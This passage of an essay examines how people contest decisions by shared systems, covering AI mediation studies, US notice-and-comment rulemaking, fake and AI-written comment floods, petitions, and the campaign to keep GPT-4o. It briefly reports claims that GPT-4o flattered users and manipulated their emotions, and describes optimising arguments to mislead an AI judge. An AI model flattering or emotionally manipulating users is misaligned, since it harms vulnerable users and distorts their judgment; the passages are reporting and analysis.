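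A preference of 56 per cent is a modest lead over human mediators, so the main attraction is that software could serve thousands of groups at once. The drawbacks arise because it is designed to find a statement that people will endorse. Tessler has acknowledged that it doesn't check facts. If everyone in the group wrongly thinks the gauge is broken, the final text may well repeat the mistake. Another common criticism is that members never answer one another's objections, although Habermas's theory was about people doing that. The rankings in steps 3 and 6 are also predictions of members' preferences, not votes they cast. Residents would need a way to compare these predictions with what members think, particularly if the council runs the software.

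### Whether the losers accept the result

In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, again including Bakker, argue that work on efficient agreement has neglected how the process affects people who still disagree. Political scientists call such people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent".

Fulay and colleagues recruited 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had earlier spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Independently of the interviews, about half saw a display that arranged other participants by their predicted support for the proposal. Those who saw it could hear recordings of these participants describing relevant experiences, and had to visit three profiles from across the range. Everyone then learned that the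 decision had gone against them.

Among people who hadn't done the interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77. It also raised willingness to comply by 0.34, though the evidence for this is weaker. People's views on the policies hardly changed, but the display seems to have made them more accepting of the outcome.

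The interview made people feel more heard but weakened the effect of the display, which raised interviewed participants' trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and reacted worse to losing. If so, people whose long, personal submissions are rejected could be harder to reconcile to the decision than if the provider had asked them for less.

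A provider could also use this kind of display to make an unfair decision look fair. The outcomes in the study were fictitious, and the researchers selected the profiles in each display to match them. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse, so trust rose in a result that no real majority had produced. The comparison also favored the display, because people without it learned almost nothing about the other voters. One participant who saw the display still objected to being told only that the majority had decided, saying "That's not a reason".

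### When one side can afford better arguments

Even a perfect judge would favour the side with the better case, and money helps to build one. An insurance company that wants more computing time for flood forecasts can hire hydrologists, while the bus riders have to write their submission after work. With access to the AI model that the town uses as its judge, the company could also try out thousands of drafts and submit the one that worked best. An experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues suggests that such selection helps. They pooled the misleading arguments that their seven models had written and chose, for each question, the one that had misled the most models. The average share of correct answers that the models abandoned rose from 50 to 62 per cent, although the share for GPT-5.1 barely changed.

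**Publishing the reasons** would let opponents reply. The council could post each distinct argument online once, with its answer and the evidence behind it, before the decision took effect. The engineers who had repaired the gauge would then see the claim that it was still broken. Publication does less good when only the insurer has the data, so the council might refuse to rely on evidence it can't release. Publication also shows everyone, including people who want to exploit the system, which arguments succeed with it.

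A free AI assistant would let any resident write as fluently as the insurer's lawyers, though it couldn't supply the hydrologists' measurements. The council could also have software rewrite every submission in the same plain style before anyone judges it. That would reduce the advantage of a confident tone, but it might also remove details an argument depends on. Some of the people Fulay and colleagues interviewed worried about this, and one feared that the AI might "change my words". Residents should be able to correct the plain version of their own submission.

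The town could also have a panel of residents, chosen by lot, make the judgment instead of the AI. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, describes two forums on chatbots and AI agents that Meta held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They brought together 1,500 people from six countries, recruited as representative samples. The participants received briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Siu, who helps to run the lab, reports that deliberation leaves people better informed and better able to weigh competing aims. Several other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, have joined a similar forum on AI agents. Siu argues that voluntary experiments like these aren't enough.

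A lottery makes places on the panel hard to buy, but a small panel can leave out a large group. If a quarter of residents depend on the buses, a panel of 12 has about a 3 per cent chance of including none of them (0.75 to the power of 12). A panel of 100 would nearly always include between 16 and 34. People can turn down the invitation, so those with free evenings may get more than their share of seats. A chatbot company has no register of residents to draw from, and if it held a lottery among accounts, anyone could improve their chances by opening more of them.

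Panels are also slow and expensive. According to Fulay and colleagues, in-person deliberation often has room for only 100 to 200 people, and an assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The town couldn't convene one for every complaint about a bus timetable. It could reserve panels for standing rules, such as how much computing time the forecasts may borrow in a flood, and for serious arguments that the council has rejected.

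A panel may also find that both sides are right. It can establish that the gauge works and the forecasts are sound, but a bus rider and a parent may still each have a good reason to want the same ten units. Their reasons don't show how many other residents want the same thing, or how much they want it.

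## Public comment: what floods of submissions did to rule-making

US federal agencies have had to take arguments from the public since 1946, when Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act. Agencies write the detailed rules that put laws into practice, such as how much pollution a power station may emit. Someone who dislikes a rule has to persuade the agency to change it for everybody, which is also the position of a shared AI system's users. The procedure is known as notice-and-comment:

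1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
2. Anyone may comment, usually through the website regulations.gov.
3. Officials consider the comments and publish the final rule with their response. They must answer significant comments but don't have to agree with them.
4. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later. People whom it harms can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem.

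The agency must therefore respond to comments but does not have to follow them, and a court can enforce the duty to respond. OpenAI has no comparable duty when it invites comments on its Model Spec.

Agencies aren't supposed to decide on a rule by counting the comments on each side. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once told several mass campaigns that a rough count might show how much interest a topic attracts, but that the bureau was legally required to base its decision on the facts and the law.

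Most rules attract few comments. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, picked ten proposed tax rules at random for *Tax Regulations* (2026). One had 11,050 comments, but four had five or fewer.

### Who gets rules changed

Businesses send many of the comments and seem to benefit most from them. Yackee and Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules between 1994 and 2001. Business interests sent over 57 per cent of the comments and public interest groups 6 per cent, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Yackee and Yackee found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew with business's share of the comments. Some of this influence may reflect good information, since a manufacturer usually knows its own factories best.

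Agencies respond to comments on prominent rules, but mostly on small points. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often.

Interest groups can also lobby the White House while its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules, which it does before an agency proposes them and again before the agency makes them final. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that the office reviewed and found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied. They found no such effect for public interest groups, but The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact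 on Rulemaking* (2020), a summary of the research, adds that those groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases.

Advocacy groups often ask many supporters to send a prepared letter. Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022) examined 1,049 such campaigns on 22 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules in *Lost in the flood?*. Prasad gives figures from an earlier version of the study in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*. That version compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments that companies and other organisations wrote themselves.

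| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average references in the EPA's response | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

According to the published article, the EPA acknowledged letter campaigns less often than other comments. Officials noticed the letters but engaged far more with the longer submissions. The average campaign letter had 223 words, and few contained scientific facts or personal experience. By contrast, one consumer group's comment on a climate rule ran to 16 pages of data and recommendations.

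Campaigns mostly demanded stricter rules, while regulated companies often wanted lighter requirements or later deadlines. An agency can grant a later deadline without rethinking the rule, so the gap between 26 and 42 per cent doesn't prove that officials preferred organisations.

Judge-Lord, in *Policy Influence*, objects to comparing mass comments with technical ones, because the same groups often send both. When the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed a rule in 2014 on which waters federal law protects, one environmental group filed a 69-page technical comment for itself and several allies. Their wider coalition of 15 organisations also mobilised more than 944,000 comments. Judge-Lord therefore asks whether coalitions do better when they add a mass campaign to their technical work.

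A sample of 256 coalitions and lone organisations provides little evidence that mass comment campaigns helped the groups that ran them. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, and legislators were more likely to get involved when groups mobilised the public. But legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public interest coalitions ran 35 of the 46 mass campaigns in the sample. An important weakness of the result is that groups choose when to campaign. If they mostly do so when they expect to lose, a campaign could help them and still appear ineffective in the data.

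Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, blame the courts for much of the imbalance. Judges generally fault an agency for failing to answer technical arguments or arguments about how to balance competing interests, but seldom for ignoring a resident's account of life beside a refinery. Officials who want a rule to survive a lawsuit therefore concentrate on submissions from people who can afford engineers and lawyers. Holm and Goodwin also found that organised interests submit enormous comments, apparently to fill the record with material for later lawsuits. Both work for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that wants more public participation, but the incentive they describe follows from the duty to answer significant comments, because courts must decide which comments were significant and can assess measurements more easily than personal accounts.

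### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more to reach customers faster. The commission received over 22 million comments, a record at the time. Arbel (2021) reported that Letitia James, New York's attorney general, investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

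Broadband for America, an industry group that supported the repeal, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. Marketing firms attracted people to websites with free offers, took their identities and made up their responses, James said in a statement quoted by WBFO (2021). The comments carried the names and personal details of real people who hadn't agreed to them, Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reported.

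The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but criticised them for ignoring warning signs. Three marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Even if we accept the companies' account, their campaign was astroturfing, because they paid for a show of public support without checking it.

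A 19-year-old college student sent another 7.7 million comments, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. The student used invented names and took the opposite side, in favour of keeping the rules. So one person with some software produced nearly as many comments as a campaign that cost millions of dollars. Checking that each named person exists would have stopped the student, but not the marketing firms, which used real people's names.

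The commission repealed the rules, but it had proposed to do so before any of these comments arrived. No one can show that the fake comments changed its mind, and legally their number shouldn't have mattered. An industry group might still pay for large numbers of comments because they are politically useful. Judge-Lord cites research suggesting that mass campaigns give officials cover for policies that face political opposition. The fakes also ruined the docket as a measure of public opinion, because they outnumbered the other comments by about four to one.

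### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules to encourage a switch from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set sales targets for electric models and charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments, but these rules drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. The board rejected them by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

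Most of what is established comes from records that the *Los Angeles Times* obtained and agency staff corroborated, in a story that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". It was hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant who is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. CiviClick says it approached more than half a million people from its own database. That would be about one email for every 25 people, a rate that a genuine campaign could plausibly achieve.

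Some of the emails still looked suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the officer's staff had written.

The agency contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. The share of the 172 messages that were unauthorised could therefore be anywhere from under 2 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply had sent theirs, to 99 per cent, if none of them had. The agency rightly said it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

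The allegations are that AI wrote the emails, that most of them were fraudulent, and that they decided the vote. CiviClick's founder, Chazz Clevinger, confirms that the company sells AI tools for personalising messages but denies using them in this campaign. The agency examined language patterns and technical data but couldn't establish whether AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation that had supported the rules, nevertheless presented AI generation as a fact in its press release, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). It announced that 22 state and local officials wanted an investigation, and acknowledged that nobody yet knew who had paid for the campaign or whether anyone had broken the law.

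Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink has said they made "a massive difference", but Klink sells such campaigns and was speaking in a sponsored article. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting to comment, and many of those against the rules worried about cost. The result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides, so the emails or any of these other pressures could have been decisive.

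Evidence of forged messages is firmer in the San Francisco Bay Area, although the known number is small. The *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that at least ten people hadn't consented to emails sent in their names to the region's air regulator. Those emails went through a different platform that also advertises AI. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had never written. CiviClick had also produced that campaign. The commissioners found out only because they replied to each person, which agencies don't do when they publish a general response to thousands of comments.

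### When copies stop looking like copies

An agency can handle a mass of form letters by grouping identical ones and reading one example. AI makes this harder because it can write a different letter for each person making the same point. GAO reported in July 2026 that the problem had reached the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.

A proposed tax rule on digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, has 44,821 comments on regulations.gov. Some commenters said they had used AI. Others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would drown out their own concerns. A rule on tax credits for hydrogen has 29,989 comments, many prompted by interest groups that gave their members templates.

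The IRS has software that finds near-duplicate comments, but has used it for only about five rules. Officials sometimes find it quicker to read by hand, because loading the comments and setting up accounts takes time. They cannot identify comments that people wrote with AI. The IRS has no AI tool for analysing comments on its rules, and its lawyers would first need to assess whether using one met their legal duties. They think officials must consider every unique comment, including those AI generated.

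GAO itself used a language model for a smaller job, sorting public suggestions for the tax authorities' 2025–26 work plan into five themes, such as housing affordability and digital assets. Such summaries help with planning but wouldn't satisfy the duty to answer comments, because an unusual and correct objection may not fit any theme. GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for mass comments, including AI-assisted ones, and lists the recommendation as still open.

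A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would require such policies across the government. Agencies would have to:

- verify, as far as possible, that a human being submitted each electronic comment;
- label mass comments, meaning an organised set of identical or substantively identical submissions from different people or organisations;
- state how many submissions they had received, if they published only one example of a mass comment;
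- adopt a policy on considering "computer-generated" comments, whose substance comes mainly from software.

The bill describes mass comments as "a vital part of the regulatory process" and wouldn't change how agencies consider them. Publishing one text with a count is sensible because it keeps the argument separate from the number of people behind it. The check for a human sender is weaker, since a marketing employee who submits a comment in a stranger's name would pass, while a disabled resident whose software submits an honest comment may fail. The bill also leaves agencies to decide which comments are substantively identical, which is hard once AI has reworded them.

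A California bill, SB 1159, goes further and would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. Its sponsor, Christopher Cabaldon, argues that writing to the government used to take some effort, which showed officials what mattered to people. That justifies giving AI-written letters less weight as evidence of strong feeling, but not ignoring the arguments in them.

### What the floods changed

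Evidence that floods change outcomes at federal agencies, where officials expect to defend a rule in court, is weak. The South Coast board may have been easier to sway. Its members are elected and appointed politicians who vote, and 20,000 angry emails may matter to a politician even if they contain no new argument.

Large numbers of comments add less work than one might expect. IRS officials told GAO that the two large dockets hadn't changed their timetables much and that they had enough staff at the time. A smaller staff might struggle, particularly if it had to read tens of thousands of reworded letters separately.

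Trust seems to have suffered most. The South Coast agency can't tell how many of its 20,000 apparent opponents were sincere, so any who were have lost some influence. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that "the less credible all comments in general will become" as AI comments multiply. People without engineers or lawyers have the most to lose, because numbers were the main thing they could offer. Stricter checks could also discourage them from commenting. Kelly Hickler, a planner who has written guidance on public comment, recommends asking for a small detail such as a postcode, because people may worry about leaks if an agency demands more.

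### If an AI reads every submission

The imaginary town's council could have an AI read every comment on next month's split of computing time, however many arrived. This would remove much of the work, but the council would still have to decide what the AI should do with the comments.

In the spirit of the House bill, the council could ask for two separate results: a list of distinct reasons, each with the council's answer, and a count of the residents who supported each reason, including how many the council had verified. The AI shouldn't see the count while it judges the reasons, because models can treat repetition as evidence. The Center for Progressive Reform makes a fair point against discarding form letters altogether, which is that companies also pay professionals to draft their comments. The count would include everyone who sent a form letter, and any personal detail a resident added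 would go on the list of reasons.

A duty to answer every distinct reason creates a new way to manipulate the process. An insurance company that wanted more computing time for flood forecasts could have its own AI write 5,000 different technical objections to the tutoring budget. Grouping duplicates wouldn't help, because there would be none. The council's AI could draft 5,000 replies in an afternoon, but perhaps nobody at the council would have read the objections or the replies. Courts limit the burden on agencies by requiring them to answer only significant comments. The council could similarly answer only objections that, if true, would change the split, and have a council member sign each answer. Somebody should also check a random sample of the objections the AI set aside.

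The AI would need instructions about what counts as a reason, or it might copy the agencies' preference for technical submissions. Suppose a hospital cleaner writes an angry letter and mentions, halfway down, that the last bus now leaves ten minutes before the night shift ends. The council can check that fact and may not have known it, even though the letter contains no data analysis.

An AI could improve on the federal procedure by writing back to commenters. GAO's auditors watched an IRS hearing in July 2025 where five officials heard two members of the public. The officials asked follow-up questions, and a senior reviewer said one speaker's response had been helpful. Officials can't question 20,000 people this way, but an AI could ask every commenter which bus, which shift and how often. Sending replies to the address the council already holds for each resident would also reveal some forged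 comments, as replies did in North Carolina.

None of this would help much if the insurer could phone a councillor after comments closed. Haeder and Yackee could study White House review because they had the draft rules agencies submitted and the final versions, and could compare them with plagiarism software. Residents could make the same comparison if the council published the AI's proposed split, the final one and a record of everyone who lobbied in between. If ten units moved from tutoring to forecasts after the deadline, the council would have to explain which argument persuaded it and who made it.

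## Petitions and protest: showing how many people object

A petition shows how many people object to a particular decision. Official petition systems usually set a signature threshold, and a petition that passes it gets a reply or a debate, but the decision doesn't have to change. In a few systems, enough objections lead to a vote. Fifty thousand signatures can force a Swiss referendum on a new law, and Facebook once let a large number of user comments trigger a vote on its policies.

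### What a signature tells the provider

A provider that can ignore a petition may still have a reason to read it. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann explained why in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993):

1. Each person knows something about how a policy has worked out for them, which the leader doesn't know.
2. Protesting costs time or effort, so people with a mild complaint mostly stay at home.
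3. The leader sees only how many people turn out, and knows that some would protest whatever the facts.
4. The leader subtracts the expected number of these committed protesters, and changes the policy if enough people remain.

If the town's council expects 200 regular campaigners to sign any petition against it, then from a petition with 300 names it learns of 100 objectors it did not expect. It would learn more if all 300 were residents who had never complained before.

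Signatures show how strongly people feel because signing takes effort. Suppose 300 parents care enough about tutoring to spend half an hour signing at the town hall, and another 2,000 residents would spend only ten seconds on it. A paper petition collects 300 names and an online one collects 2,300. The online count shows how widely people share the complaint, but the council can no longer tell whether anyone feels strongly. Requiring a lot of effort also hides some strong objections, because a parent who works nights may care a great deal and never get to the town hall.

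False signatures cause a different problem. Suppose the council promises a reply to any petition with 500 signatures.

| Share of signatures that are false | Real people behind 500 signatures | Signatures needed for 500 real people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 |
| 20% | 400 | 625 |
| 50% | 250 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 100 | 2,500 |

Checking identities would be a better remedy than raising the council's threshold to 2,500. The higher threshold would mostly hurt honest petitioners, who would need a quarter of the town to sign. A company with 100 real supporters could buy the other 2,400 names for $1,200, at about 50 cents each, the price of the fake net neutrality comments.

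### What official e-petitions achieve

The British government must respond to a petition on Parliament's website that gets 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000. *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2017) tracked 20,000 British petitions and found that over 99 per cent failed to reach 10,000 and only 0.1 per cent reached 100,000. Most of the growth in signatures came very early, so a group that can email a long list of supporters on the first day has a large advantage.

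The White House raised the threshold for a response on its petition site from 5,000 signatures to 25,000 and then to 100,000 in less than two years, as signatures became easier to collect. A 2013 petition that passed the threshold asked the government to let people unlock their mobile phones for use on other networks. The White House was willing to support the change and agreed to the request. Congress changed the law the following year.

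Very large petitions have failed when the government was unwilling. After the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, more than four million people signed a petition for a second vote. The House of Commons Petitions Committee removed about 77,000 signatures as fraudulent. About 39,000 signatures had apparently come from Vatican City, which has fewer than 1,000 residents. The petition still had about forty times the signatures it needed to qualify for a debate, and the removed names were only about 2 per cent of the final total, but they gave opponents a reason to dismiss it. Members of Parliament debated the petition that September, and the government refused a second referendum. In 2019 a petition to cancel Brexit collected six million signatures, and the government refused that too after a debate.

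### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The clearest case of users contesting an AI provider's decision concerns GPT-4o, the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for 451 days. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no notice and that older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5.

Users protested on Reddit and X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave way within about a day, writing "ok, we hear you all on 4o". By 12 August all paying users had the model back, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman calling the sudden removal "a mistake".

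Altman had also said that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep older models. In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT was using a different model for some emotional conversations even when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this and called it a safety measure. One petition against the practice, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, gathered about 500 signatures.

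On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered the warmth and help with creative work that people had missed. The main petition to keep GPT-4o had 21,900 signatures shortly after the withdrawal, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). OpenAI did not reverse its decision, though business and education customers kept limited access until April.

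The campaign continued with smaller demands. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes a vigil on 28 February at which some thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it, or at least to promise not to delete them. By October the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and OpenAI had not responded to these requests. Its rival Anthropic had already made a promise of the second kind in November 2025, when it said it would preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

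Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but that access is ending too. OpenAI's schedule lists GPT-4o's last general-purpose text versions for shutdown on 14 January 2027, with three months' notice. The same page sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline.

### Who protested, and what they asked for

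In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag in the first week of protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13 per cent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it.

Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a protest about rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. Among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the figure was 51.6 per cent, but there were only 31 of them. They were no more likely than other posts to express grief. This fits the idea that people resented the way OpenAI made the change as well as the change itself. Part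 of the link may be vocabulary, since somebody who writes that a company forced a change on them is already complaining about consent.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 48 per cent made a specific demand, and many made more than one.

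| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its changes and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop rerouting chats or restricting the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop stigmatising the model's users | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Provide fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
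| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 4% |
| Compensate users or offer other redress | 1% |

Wu hasn't yet checked whether the coding of demands is reliable, so the gap between the two most common demands means little. We can be more confident that many campaigners wanted a say in how OpenAI retires models and that hardly any wanted money.

Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users agreed, because both covered only people who used the campaign's hashtag. Posts are also a poor substitute for signatures, because a petition should count each person once and the average account in Wu's data posted about ten times.

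### Why the first protest won and the second lost

The size of the protest doesn't explain the different outcomes, because posting in Wu's data peaked around the February withdrawal, when the campaign lost, rather than in August, when it won.

OpenAI's explanation is that users had moved on, but even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated it at about 100,000 people a day, assuming 100 million daily users. The same share of the 700 million weekly users in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* would be 700,000.

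In a February petition, campaigners disputed the percentage, pointing out that free users couldn't select GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. This is a fair objection to using the figure as a measure of how many people wanted the model. OpenAI had effectively replaced the petition with its own count, and it controlled the default setting that influenced the result. By Lohmann's reasoning, though, people who switched back every day gave a stronger signal than people who signed once.

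OpenAI also faced more legal risk by 2026. Families had begun suing the company in August 2025, and plaintiffs in seven lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. No public evidence shows how much the lawsuits, the cost of running an old model and the falling usage each influenced the decision.

The August demand was also unusually easy to meet, because OpenAI could put GPT-4o back on a menu without taking GPT-5 away from anyone. A petition for more tutoring in the town would be harder to grant, because other residents would lose computing time.

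The campaign won six months of access for paying users and an admission that the sudden removal was wrong. OpenAI also says the feedback directly shaped the personality and settings of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But users gained no procedure for contesting the next retirement. They protested again in November 2026, when OpenAI set a date for withdrawing GPT-5.6 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Another petition that month, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), opposed the retirement of older voice features.

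### Does attachment make a protest less valid?

Some critics thought the protest was evidence for retiring GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the argument that training had made the model prone to flattery and to mirroring users' emotions, and that it pleased people so well that they resisted its removal. On this view, the signatures partly reflect the model's effect on its users.

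There is some evidence that GPT-4o was less safe for vulnerable people. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o and two newer models. All three models averaged 8.7 to 8.8 out of 10 for empathy. GPT-4o was worse than GPT-5-mini at recognising a crisis (8.4 against 9.2) but better at avoiding unsafe advice (9.7 against 9.3). When a 17-year-old character disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

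These results don't show that users imagined the difference they complained about. An AI judge built by the first author's company gave the scores, with no human ratings for comparison, and GPT-5-mini isn't the model OpenAI offered the protesters as a replacement. OpenAI accepted that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

On the other side, councils don't usually ignore a petition to save a park just because the signatories love it. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber told Quiroz-Gutierrez that attachment to a chatbot is unsurprising when people feel strongly about cars and houses. Some users also had practical reasons. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one who called the model "a vital accessibility aid". Among the posts in Wu's data that gave a reason, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing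 relationship. But 29 per cent appealed to users' rights and 28 per cent to the lack of an equivalent alternative, so a provider that discounted every attached user would still have many objections to answer.

I think users' attachment to a model is a poor reason to refuse to hear their objections, but it is reasonable to consider when choosing a remedy. Someone who will grieve for a model has a strong claim to long notice and help with the change. They have a weaker claim to keep it running if it endangers other users, and people the model harmed were unlikely to post under #keep4o.

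### What keeps a challenge going

A protest can win one reversal and leave nothing behind for the next dispute. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compared four older technologies that were supposed to act for their users: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters. They concluded that users can sustain a collective challenge only under three conditions:

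1. **Public observability.** People must be able to see what the system does without the company's cooperation. Volunteers could list advertising domains for ad blockers because anyone could observe them. Outsiders have never been able to see how large platforms choose and rank their recommendations.
2. **Independent infrastructure.** People need somewhere to apply their knowledge that the company doesn't control. The volunteers' lists survived when Google restricted ad blockers in its Chrome browser, but Chrome could no longer run them in full. The Firefox browser still could.
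3. **Governance that sustains contestation.** There must be a formal way to challenge a decision. Investment advisers in the United States answer to a regulator whose rules are open to public comment and review in court.

Spam filtering shows why satisfied users aren't enough. Volunteers once kept public lists of suspected spammers, and people argued openly about who belonged on them. Large email companies replaced these lists with software trained on private data. Inboxes improved, but people whose legitimate messages went missing lost the public forum where they could object. Gamba and colleagues don't claim that the improvement required this loss. Four cases, interpreted by the people who chose them, can't prove that all three conditions are necessary, but they help explain what happened to GPT-4o.

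The GPT-4o campaigners could notice changes in the model's replies, but they couldn't check OpenAI's usage figure. They couldn't run the model without OpenAI, although some tried to build imitations through its API. They also had no procedure to invoke. Their demands for explanations, published weights and a say in retirements closely match the three conditions.

The comparison also covers AI agents, which act for a user, for example by shopping or booking travel. Many connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and later gave to an industry foundation. Anyone can propose a change to the standard, but eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, hold the seats on the foundation's governing board, and users' organisations have no formal standing. The foundation would have no duty to reply to a petition against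 one of its decisions, even if 100,000 people signed it.

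## Voting: ballots, ratings and the limits of honest reporting

A vote gives a fuller picture of what users want than a petition does, because it counts the people who like a decision as well as those who object to it, provided that they vote honestly. Ben, one of the three delegates in the town's budget vote, kept his least favourite plan from winning by voting against his first choice. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that, for a choice like this one, a dictatorship is the only voting rule under which nobody can ever gain by voting dishonestly.

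### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem covers rules that take a ranking of the options from every voter and name one winner. If at least three options can win, and voters may rank the options in any order, then every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship. The terms have exact meanings:

- **One winner** means that the same ballots always elect the same single option, with no element of chance.
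- **An option can win** if some set of ballots would elect it. Printing a plan on the ballot isn't enough if the rule could never choose it.
- **Any order** means that the rule has to cope with every possible ranking, however odd.
- **Strategyproof** means, as before, that no single voter can gain from a false ballot. One exception, under any combination of other people's votes, is enough for a rule to fail.
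- **A dictatorship** is a rule under which one particular voter's favourite, among the options that can win, always wins.

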